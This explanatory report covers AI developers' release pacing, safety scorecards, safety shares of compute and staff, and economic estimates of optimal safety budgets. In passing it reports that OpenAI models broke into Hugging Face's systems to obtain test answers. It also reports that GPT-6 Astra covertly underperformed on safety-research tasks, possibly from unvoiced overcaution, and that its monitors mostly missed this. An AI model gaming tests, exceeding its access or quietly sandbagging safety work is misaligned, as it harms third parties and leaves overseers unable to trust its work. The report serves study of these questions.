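Anthropic has told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of model releases to remain competitive, because new models bring in customers and revenue, according to The Indian Express' account of its draft prospectus. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of its revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old, and that Anthropic warned its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors who do not adopt them. Anthropic also said in its public filing that its models may develop too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them in time, CBS News reports. The company is unlikely to have exaggerated these statements, since they make its shares harder to sell.

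Anthropic's revenue gives a rough estimate of what a delayed release costs. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the 80% from recent models comes to $13.4 billion, or about $1 billion a week. If a new model comes out six weeks late, most customers will keep using the old one. Suppose Anthropic loses a tenth of the roughly $6.2 billion that recent models would earn in that time, or about $620 million. For society, the delay is worth that cost if six more weeks of testing cut the risk of a $62 billion accident by at least one percentage point. A company that expects to pay for only a quarter of the damage would need a cut of four points before the delay made financial sense. A delay that loses more customers costs proportionately more, so a strong rival release during those weeks could make waiting much more expensive.

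Safety and revenue can still conflict after a release. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules or commercial terms, which works out to about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. It keeps taking their money while it investigates. It may have good reasons, since cutting off a customer on suspicion alone would be unfair, but it also earns more the longer an investigation takes.

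Anthropic has kept up its pace of releases. Tech Trenches points out that Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei publicly asked the industry to slow down, and that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. But the company did delay the start of training for its next model from November to January, "by at least six weeks", to improve its security and alignment work. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then, and that the decision had nothing to do with any incident. He is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety, security and alignment. Anthropic is also holding some newer models back from general release until its filters against misuse improve.

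Postponing the start of training costs a company less today than postponing a sale, because the affected products are still months away. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its delay became news, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is little evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The six-week delay could still matter later if rivals do not wait.

### Before or after the damage

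Whether a company holds back before or after an incident is a better guide to its caution than how much restraint it announces. In roughly half of the 2026 cases and the two earlier ones included for comparison, the company held back before an incident, and in the rest it did so after one.

| What the company held back | Had something already gone wrong outside the company? | Effect on releases |
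|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: full version of GPT-2, 2019 | No | Nine months' delay |
| OpenAI: flattering version of GPT-4o, 2025 | Yes, users had complained | Withdrawn within days of launch |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos, February to June 2026 | No | About four months' delay |
| Anthropic: three days of training and changes to environments, February and April 2026 | No | None that outsiders know of |
| OpenAI: training of its newest models, July 2026 | Yes, the Hugging Face break-in | GPT-6 Astra still came out in September |
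| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Not with this model, but with others that summer | Cancelled, with a successor seven weeks later |
| Anthropic: start of training for its next model, autumn 2026 | Yes, though Amodei says the delay is unrelated | None yet |

Companies acted early when their own tests showed a specific danger in a product they were about to sell. Mythos, for example, could find flaws in every major browser, and the criminal uses were obvious. They acted late on dangers in their own routines. In July, OpenAI had the right monitors but had not switched them on for the tests that needed them. Anthropic had spent the spring hardening its security without looking closely at its outside testers. Both companies fixed the problem within weeks of a public embarrassment, which suggests that neither technology nor money was the obstacle.

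The evidence for the safety claim is mixed. The market's defenders can fairly say that two fierce rivals both withheld strong models within one year. Their opponents can reply that OpenAI's expensive overhaul came only after its models had broken into another company. The damage was also limited partly by luck, because the models broke in to get the answers to a test. With a more harmful goal, they would have done much more damage before the company learned from the accident.

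### What independent scorecards measure

Several organisations grade companies' safety practices. The best known is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of advanced AI. For the December 2025 edition, its staff used public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies to collect evidence on 35 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release. Eight independent experts then gave the companies American-style letter grades. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on planning for the most extreme risks.

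SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies more narrowly on risk management, meaning how they identify dangers, set limits and check that they stay within them. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025.

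The rankings agree on who is ahead among the large American developers and give even the leaders poor marks, but they predicted little about 2026. The two companies at the top of the Safety Index were the ones whose models broke into real systems seven months later. This is partly because scorecards mostly grade published policies, and no published policy would have revealed that OpenAI's monitors were switched off for one kind of test. The leading companies also build some of the most capable models, which can escape from environments that would contain weaker ones, and they search harder for problems. A low grade for a company that discloses nothing is therefore more informative than a middling grade for one that discloses a lot.

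### What the record cannot show

Nobody can know what these companies would have done without rivals. OpenAI might have cut its testing time in 2025 even with no competitors. Anthropic delayed Mythos for four months when it believed it had a lead, and might have waited longer if nobody had been behind it, or released the model sooner if it had been trailing. The cleanest test would compare a company's planned release dates with its actual ones, before and after a rival's launch, but companies don't share the planned dates. Tech Trenches makes this complaint about Anthropic's latest delay, noting that no outsider saw the original November date and none will see the day training starts. The author still believes the schedule changed, because Anthropic also mentioned a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

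Cautious decisions that stay private are missing as well. A developer that shelves eight unsafe models in a year and announces one of them looks the same from outside as a developer that shelves one and announces it. A company may keep quiet about a failed model because the news could worry customers and reveal its work to rivals, or it may publicise its restraint to look responsible. Tech Trenches suspects the second motive and lists Anthropic warnings that fell close to the company's product launches and funding rounds, but admits there is no proof that anyone timed them. With so many launches and funding rounds in a year, some warnings would fall near one by chance.

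Motives are unclear even when the decision is public. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* links OpenAI's postponed stock market listing to growing safety risks, while Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI first wanted to see how investors received Anthropic. Both may be true. Amodei has said that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each of Anthropic's sacrifices, too. Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as saying that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. The Mythos delay supports this claim, but for most of the other occasions the public has only his word.

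The list of incidents misleads in the other direction, because developers that catch more of their incidents look more dangerous. If two developers each have ten break-outs in a year, and one catches eight while the other catches two, the careful one appears four times as dangerous. Anthropic found its July incidents only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to check. Google and Meta have since reported cases of their own. Other developers have reported none, which may be because their models behaved well or because they had no monitors.

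Outside investigators can fill some of these gaps, and the companies have begun to give them access. METR and Redwood Research examined how OpenAI's models behaved in the Hugging Face incident and published their own report. METR also worked inside Anthropic from August to October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

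## Measuring how much is spent on safety

Outsiders need to know a company's safety share, the part of its computing power, staff or money that goes to safety work, to judge how much safety work it routinely does. A delayed release or an emergency pause only shows how the company behaved during one difficult period. Few developers publish their safety share, and the available figures measure different things.

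### One week at Anthropic

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026. In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. Within the part of that research that AI systems carried out themselves, the safety share was about 12%. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* report the figures the same way.

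Other news reports misstated the figures. EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), took the 12% to mean that AI-driven research used 12% of all research computing. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". But the figures exclude computing used to serve customers, and monitoring is only one kind of safety work.

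If safety gets 12% of the computing used for AI-driven research and 6% of all research computing, AI-driven research can use at most half of the total, because 12% of half is already 6%. If AI-driven research uses a quarter, safety gets about 4% of the rest. Large training runs probably explain part of the difference, since they take a great deal of computing and count as capability research.

The 12% may become the more important number as AI agents do more of the research. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. When agents do the research, computing power replaces staff, so *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how much of a developer's research budget goes to computing and equipment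 instead of people, and whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety work.

One week is a small sample, however. Suppose safety projects use 6 units of computing every week and all research normally uses 100. In a week when a big training run doubles the total to 200, the safety share falls from 6% to 3%, although nobody has cut any safety work. A pause in training raises the share. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summer pause came with a shift of resources towards safety. Both would raise its safety share, but the pause would do so without adding any safety work. Anthropic expects its own numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together.

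### Work that serves safety and capability at once

Anthropic calls its figures conservative, partly because, Soni reports, it counted projects as capability work when they advanced safety and capability equally. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the figures also leave out the computing used to run safety classifiers, which are smaller models that check customers' requests and the answers to them for misuse.

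The rule for counting safety projects can affect the reported safety share as much as the spending itself does. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computing for research: 3 for projects that help only safety, 3 for projects that mainly help safety but also improve capability a little, 6 for projects that help both equally, and 88 for capability research. The safety share is 6% if mainly-safety projects count, as Anthropic's rule seems to imply. It is 3% if any benefit to capability disqualifies a project, and 12% if any benefit to safety qualifies it.

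Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, prefer the strictest rule. They want companies to log every computing job, sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. They are strict because the rule is meant for pacing, and a company whose capability work is limited would be tempted to relabel some of it as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err towards calling work capability. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does as capability work, because it would leave companies no computing for safety research.

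A rule that counts only safety work that doesn't improve capability works for pacing, but it underestimates a company's safety effort. If Anthropic repairs a flawed training task so that its model stops cheating, the model becomes both safer and better at its job, so the repair doesn't count. The rule is still useful in the dispute over whether commercial incentives produce enough safety work. Companies have the least commercial reason to do work that doesn't improve capability, so a shortfall is most likely to show up there.

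Audits also have a margin of error, which Dean and Larsen think thorough checks could keep to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to cheat. In their example, pacing cuts capability research from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, and an auditor could easily confirm a change that large. But if the error means percentage points of total computing, it is as large as the entire share of Anthropic's research that goes to safety. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems so they can monitor its figures.

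### What the 6% is a share of

Anthropic's 6% is a share of research computing, so safety's share of all the company's computing must be smaller. If about 73% of a company's computing is not used to serve paying customers, and all of that is research, then 6% of research computing is about 4.4% of the total (0.73 × 6%).

The 73% is only an assumption, and the real proportion varies widely between companies. Epoch AI has estimated what three developers spent on computing for research and for running models. It based its figures for Anthropic on press reports, and those for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai on documents the companies published before listing their shares. None of the breakdowns lists safety spending separately, so the last column applies Anthropic's 6% to each company for comparison.

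| Developer and period | Research computing | Computing to run models for users | Research as a share of the two | 6% of research as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | 3.6% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 4.7% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 5.7% |

Z.ai would have the highest share in the last column only because it had so few customers to serve. When a developer's sales grow quickly, safety's share of its total computing will fall even if the developer spends more on safety every month.

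Some of a company's computing goes to neither research nor sales. In an invented disclosure that Dean and Larsen use as a model, 7% of the computing sits idle and 4% runs classifiers that guard against misuse. Another 4% goes to non-capability research, which includes safety research. The company could truthfully report its share as 6% of its research, 4% of its computing, or 8% of its computing with the classifiers included. Two companies' figures are therefore comparable only if both state what they counted and what total they divided it by.

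### Other developers and OpenAI's 20% pledge

No other developer appears to have published a figure like Anthropic's. Companies with low figures have the least reason to publish them, so Anthropic's 6% may well be higher than the industry average.

The closest figure from OpenAI is for its new safety monitoring, which the company says adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If the 20% is relative to the work being monitored, monitoring makes up about 17% of the combined total (20 of every 120 units). That is about three times Anthropic's figure, but it doesn't show that OpenAI is more careful, because OpenAI's figure covers protective measures and leaves out safety research, while Anthropic's covers research and leaves out the classifiers.

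OpenAI also made the best-known promise to set aside a share of its resources for safety. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team called Superalignment, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote on leaving that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported soon afterwards, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never come close to providing the 20% and had repeatedly turned down requests for chips.

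Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the team would have received less than the 20% figure seemed to suggest. The figure applied to the computing the company had secured by mid-2023. Suppose that was 100 units, of which the team was due 20, and OpenAI's computing then doubled every year. By 2026 the company would have 800 units, and the team's 20 would be 2.5% of them. OpenAI also did not say how it would spread the team's computing over the four years, and it appointed no auditor, so an outsider could not have told in any given month whether it was keeping the pledge.

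### Staff

Counting people avoids some of these problems, but outsiders have to guess who works on safety. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. The firm counted generously, including people with vague job titles, safety fellows on temporary contracts and outsiders who report bugs for a reward.

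OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but declined to give their own numbers. Anthropic said the figure of 119 safety staff "materially understates" how many of its employees work on reducing the dangers of advanced AI, because people in all its key teams do such work. This is plausible, but a company that knows the right number could publish it. The total of 11,000 employees also includes sales, legal and office staff. If half of all employees were researchers and engineers, nearly 7% of them would work on safety.

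Estimates of safety spending depend heavily on whether they count security work. In April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, more than all the safety staff that Glass.ai found at the company. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it was moving more than 100 employees, about 2% of its September workforce, to safety and security in November, and had already moved dozens, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Security work protects the public, but it also protects Anthropic's trade secrets, which any company would pay to protect. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it would have had good reason to fix many of them even if it did not develop AI.

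### Money

Accounts of Anthropic's share prospectus give many figures for computing and none for safety. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, the company has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and most of the deals cannot be cancelled. They include $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. Thezvi estimates Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

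Published numbers allow a rough estimate of Anthropic's spending on computing for safety. In the first half of 2026, the company spent more on computing than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025. If 60% to 73% of $7.3 billion went to research and 6% of that went to safety, safety work used about $260 million to $320 million of computing in six months, or up to 2% of the company's revenue in the period. The estimate leaves out salaries and classifiers, and it applies one week's share to half a year. It could also be too high, because Anthropic's sales grew so fast that customers probably used a larger part of its computing than in 2025.

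The same sum is several times the yearly budget of the UK AI Security Institute. A company that spends a small share of a very large budget on safety can therefore fund more safety work than a whole public body does, although the two may choose different work.

### Published research

Safety papers are easier to count than safety spending. Researchers used a language model to identify safety papers, based on titles and abstracts, among all those accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. In 2019 the conferences accepted nine safety papers, or 0.3% of the total. In 2026 they accepted 999, or 8.3%, not yet counting NeurIPS. The share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%.

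The count of safety papers is strong evidence that safety has become a normal research topic, but weak evidence about companies. Among the 2026 safety papers whose full text the researchers could check, only 150 of 954 had a verified link to a safety organisation, programme or funder on their list, which included the large AI companies. The rest came from elsewhere, such as university groups. Papers also rarely credited philanthropic funders. Over all the years, they credited Open Philanthropy 120 times and the next most frequent philanthropic funder only ten times. The count also gives a paper that cost $10,000 the same weight as one that cost $10 million.

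Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 concern interpretability and 457 concern alignment training. Only nine concern control, which means limiting the damage that a misaligned model could do, and three concern biological risks. These numbers are small partly because the count leaves out blogs and workshops, where safety researchers often publish. The model that sorted the papers by topic also made some mistakes.

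For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had a language model classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. Safety's share of what Anthropic published fell steadily up to 2025, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Readers soon pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate website, which Finke had not searched. A larger problem is that companies keep most of their work on improving frontier models secret and publish safety research more freely, so a company could double its secret capability research without changing its published safety share. Finke doubts that the figures reflect how much safety research the companies actually do.

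### What the spending buys

All these measures count the resources that go into safety work, which can obscure the results. Some spending, including much alignment training, improves the product in ways that customers already reward. Suppose a company spends $100 million on what it calls safety, $80 million of it to stop the model from insulting customers or refusing harmless requests. Only the remaining $20 million goes toward dangers that buyers don't notice. An official would learn much more from a breakdown by type of harm than from the total.

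Safety spending can also fund poor work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did less work on safety research than on other research and didn't tell its users. Staff first noticed this in August. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that one researcher using Astra to study how models sabotage work made no progress for days, then advanced quickly after switching to another model.

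To test the suspicion, OpenAI gave Astra pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capability research. It then scored the work against requirements that Astra could not see. Astra met about 10% of the requirements on the safety versions and 16% on the capability versions. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about equally well on both.

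Open refusals explained only about one percentage point of the gap. When OpenAI also left out every case in which the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank to 0.75 points. OpenAI's best guess is that Astra had become too cautious. Some safety research sounds harmful because it can involve training a model to evade its monitors, and Astra may have held back without saying so. OpenAI found no sign that the model was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, but it could not rule out motives that the written reasoning did not reveal, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which is a problem because safety researchers are especially likely to give that instruction.

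Thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, treats this as one of the most alarming failures a model could have, because a model that quietly spoils safety research could help produce a less safe successor. Even the milder explanation is a problem for anyone measuring safety by spending. Suppose a developer gives 12% of its AI-driven research computing to safety, and its model achieves 10/16 as much there as in capability research. Of every 100 units of computing, the 12 used for safety then produce as much as 7.5 would in capability research, so safety's share of the useful work is about 8%. Real projects won't match the test scores exactly, but a developer that doubled its safety computing would still get less for its money than its figures implied, and it might not find out for months.

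### Why a low share does not prove neglect

Safety's share of research computing (6%) or staff (3.4%) doesn't by itself show that companies neglect it. Anthropic says that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model, and that some of it relies more on human expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. For example, a team can spend a year designing a better test for deception and use very little computing, whereas a few people training a new model use an enormous amount.

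The share of its research budget that a company spends on safety is also a poor guide to whether it has done enough. Suppose the safety programme for a new model costs $300 million, whatever the company's size. A developer with a research budget of $10 billion can pay for it with 3% of that budget. A developer with a budget of $1 billion that spends 20% on safety has only $200 million, so it leaves a third of the programme undone. A high share can even be a bad sign if a company has to spend heavily to repair damage that it could have prevented cheaply.

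A share is more useful for following one company over time. If Anthropic's 6% fell to 3% over a year, with the same counting rule and no unusual training runs, while its models became more dangerous, the company would need to explain the drop. To judge whether 6% was too little, an official needs to know how much harm the next dollar of safety work would prevent.

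## Estimating how much safety work would be enough

A safety budget is large enough when the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm. Several economists have estimated that point for a catastrophe that kills everyone. Their answers range from nothing to nearly everything a country consumes. Most of that spread comes from different guesses about how likely the catastrophe is and how much of the risk money can remove.

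### What avoiding a small risk is worth

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to judge safety rules. It is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is roughly the figure the agencies use.

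At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. The US economy produces about $85,000 per person in a year, so people should be willing to give up more than a year's output to remove the risk completely. For about 340 million Americans, that totals $34 trillion.

Jones cites the Covid-19 pandemic as a precedent. The United States gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

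The safety budget should depend on how much of the risk the work would remove, as well as on the size of the risk. The $100,000 is the value of removing all of the risk, which no available programme would do. Suppose two programmes each cost $1 trillion. One would remove half of the 1% risk, which is worth $17 trillion, far more than the programme costs. The other would remove a hundredth of the risk, which is worth $340 billion, or $660 billion less than the programme costs.

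### From a risk to a share of GDP

Jones therefore adds an assumption about what money achieves. In his baseline, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction that arrives once, after ten years. Half of the risk is beyond remedy. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest, and a second year's GDP would remove half of what then remained. If x is total spending measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

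0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^x

Jones then looks for the level of spending at which one more dollar on safety benefits people as much as a dollar of consumption. Giving no weight to future generations, he gets 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This result is very sensitive to individual assumptions.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
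|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years, not ten | 10.2% |
| People also care about one future generation as large as today's population | 29.5% |

Jones does not know the right values, so he also ran the calculation 10 million times with values drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, because the risk was tiny or money would do little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," Jones said in the article, but he added that it was far above current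 spending.

### A problem with the baseline

The baseline answer is inconsistent with the $100,000 that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, so people would be paying about four times what it is worth to them.

The cause appears to be a mix-up of units in the March 2025 working paper. Its equations measure income and spending per decade but value a life at 180 years of consumption without converting that to 18 decades, which makes safety look ten times as valuable as it should. With the conversion, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline buys about 40 cents of benefit, and the best budget is zero. The published percentages then apply to risks ten times as high, so 8.3% of GDP is the best budget for a 5% risk rather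 than a 0.5% risk.

Some people put the risk that high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording, though they were not asked about the next ten years in particular. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, the corrected baseline does not support spending several per cent of GDP.

Safety work can still be worthwhile at a 1% risk. The zero follows from the assumptions that reducing the risk by a quarter of a percentage point takes a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, and that the first billion dollars reduces risk hardly more than the thousandth billion. Real safety budgets are thousands of times smaller, and some precautions at that scale are very cheap. OpenAI, for example, needed only to switch on monitors it already had to get a warning of the Hugging Face break-in.

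Jones also gives a simpler formula that suits small budgets better. For modest sums, the best budget is roughly

effectiveness × risk × value of the lives at stake

where effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum, meaning that 1% more spending would lower the risk by a ten-thousandth of its size. With a 1% risk, the budget comes to $1,000 a person (0.01 × 1% × $10 million), or $340 billion for the United States. Spread over ten years, that is $34 billion a year, about 0.1% of GDP. Jones puts it at 1.8% of GDP, but the same confusion of years and decades affects that figure.

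### A planner who would give up a tenth of consumption

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach much larger estimates in *The Economics of p(doom)*. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity or permanently takes away its control over its future. Growiec and Prettner ask what share of consumption a planner who wants the best for everyone would give up every year, forever, to eliminate this risk.

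Even with a low estimate of the risk, their planner gives up at least 10%. That estimate assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone immediately, plus a 1% chance that an initially friendly AI later goes wrong, cannot be corrected and kills everyone after 50 years. If the economy grows by 30% a year, the share is about 25% when the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, and 96% when the discount rate is 0.2%.

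Four assumptions push these shares up:

- AI has already taken over the main decisions in the economy, and the 1% risks apply only after that. Growiec and Prettner match them to the view of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is a well-known sceptic about extinction. But their own illustration of his view gives such a takeover a chance of only 0.5%, so the danger seen from today is 200 times smaller.
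- If all goes well, the economy grows between 5% and 40% a year for ever. At 30%, people would consume about three million times as much after 50 years, so extinction costs them an almost unimaginable fortune.
- Extra consumption never stops adding to happiness, although each doubling adds only as much as the last. Growiec and Prettner call this the cautious choice. If the benefit of more consumption levels off, as they think more realistic, the planner would give up almost everything or refuse to build the AI at all.
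- The payment removes the danger completely and for certain.

The last assumption makes the result a ceiling on spending, like Jones's $100,000. Nobody knows how to buy a guarantee, at 10% of consumption or any other price. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal", but willingness to pay for a perfect remedy cannot show that on its own, because it measures only how much a remedy would be worth if someone found one.

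### Dividing one developer's computing power

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks how much of a frontier developer's computing power should go to safety research if a regulator could set the split, and who should get less as a result. Gan starts by assuming a split of 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Under that split, AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people lose control of it.

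Safety research builds knowledge that lowers all later danger. Half of that knowledge accumulates without dedicated computing, for example from watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing devoted to safety, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The regulator may reduce the value customers receive over those 18 months by 11.5%, or about two months' worth of service. If customers give up the same share throughout, safety research's share of computing rises to 14.8%, customers' share falls to 35.2%, and the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 58%. If safety research instead starts with more than a third of the computing and falls back to 5% by the halfway point, the chance drops to 51% with the same loss to customers. The early start works better because knowledge gained early protects against nearly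 all the danger still to come, and because customers lose least at the start, when models are weaker and computing is scarcer.

The computing could come from capability research instead. This slows progress, so safety researchers have more time before each new level of danger. Moving one percentage point from research to safety cuts the total hazard about 25% more than moving one from customers, but it delays completion by about three days, and customers then wait longer for the better models. Which source is cheaper depends on what happens once the strongest model is finished:

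- If customers can immediately use all the computing that research no longer needs, a delay is expensive and the extra computing should come from customers.
- If they cannot, the best steady rule cuts research from 50% to 41%, leaves customers at 45% and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 55%.

The answer also reverses if research takes more than about 64% of a company's computing. Anthropic seems to exceed that share. Its accounts show that at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers.

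These results describe a scenario built on two judgements from the AI Futures Project. One is the 75% starting risk, which Gan's race model also uses. The other is that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%, which Gan used to set the productivity of safety research. The well-timed rule cuts a starting risk of 25% to 14%, and one of 5% to 2.6%. The proportional reduction is similar in both cases, so it is more believable than any of the risk levels. The model also has only one developer and represents its rivals as a fixed limit on delay.

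Gan's rules do not determine how much safety would be enough, because the amount of value customers sacrifice is an input. If customers gave up 69% of the service's value instead of 11.5%, the best rules Gan tested would still leave a risk of 14% to 21%.

### A third of research budgets

Gan also cites the best-known numerical target, from a 2024 *Science* paper in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year on research, that would be at least $3.3 billion, compared with $600 million at Anthropic's 6%. The comparison is inexact because "ethical use" is broader than safety research.

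The one-third share is a judgement about priorities and is not based on an estimate of harm. It is in the same range as Gan's results. A steady 14.8% of all computing is about 23% of the computing used for both kinds of research, and the well-timed rule begins above 40%. This is weak confirmation, because Gan's shares would have been different if customers had sacrificed more or less.

Legislators can write a fixed share into a rule, and the required safety spending then grows automatically as a company spends more on making its models stronger. But safety needs do not rise in proportion to budgets, so a third may be too little for a small developer and more than a very large one can usefully spend.

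### Guessed probabilities

Critics can fairly say that every one of these budgets depends on an invented probability, since there are no past cases of civilisations building advanced AI from which to calculate one. Growiec and Prettner list published estimates of p(doom) that range from below 0.01% (LeCun) to above 95% (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky), including 0.38% from a group of forecasters chosen for their good records. They decline to pick one. In Jones's simpler formula, the best budget is proportional to the risk, so this range alone could change the budget almost ten-thousandfold.

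A government that spends nothing on AI safety because it can't estimate the risk is acting as if the risk were close to zero. It could instead start with a programme's cost and calculate how much the programme would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. At $10 million per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are valued at $3.4 quadrillion, so a $300 million programme is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by about one in 11 million. Officials can consider whether a reduction of that size is plausible without knowing whether the total risk is 0.1% or 10%.

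This test is too easy to pass. Supporters of almost any project labelled as safety work can claim it has a one-in-11-million effect, and nobody can prove otherwise. The test can show that a serious programme doesn't need a large effect to be worthwhile, but funders cannot use it to choose between two programmes.

### Too few people to spend it on

Useful spending on safety is also limited by the number of people who can do the work well. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about 400 people worldwide were working on AI alignment in 2022. The number has certainly grown. If it is now ten times as high, and each researcher costs $1 million a year including computing, the field can absorb about $4 billion a year. Spending $34 billion a year would require 34,000 researchers. Raising the budget to that level overnight would mostly push up the salaries of the existing 4,000 and pay newcomers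 to do poor work.

The shortage of trained researchers limits how fast spending can grow more than how large it can become. A budget that began at $2 billion and doubled each year would reach $32 billion after four years, and four years is enough time to train researchers. Some safety work also needs skills that are less scarce. For example, security engineers can harden a company's systems without having studied alignment. Outside researchers often lack computing power more than ideas.

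AI systems could fill part of the gap, but GPT-6 Astra covertly did poor work on safety tasks, which suggests that a funder should not simply count AI agents as extra researchers.

### Returns nobody has measured

The effect of safety spending is even less certain than the size of the risk. Researchers at least publish estimates of the risk and argue over them. No data support Jones's assumption that spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable danger, or Gan's figure for the productivity of safety research.

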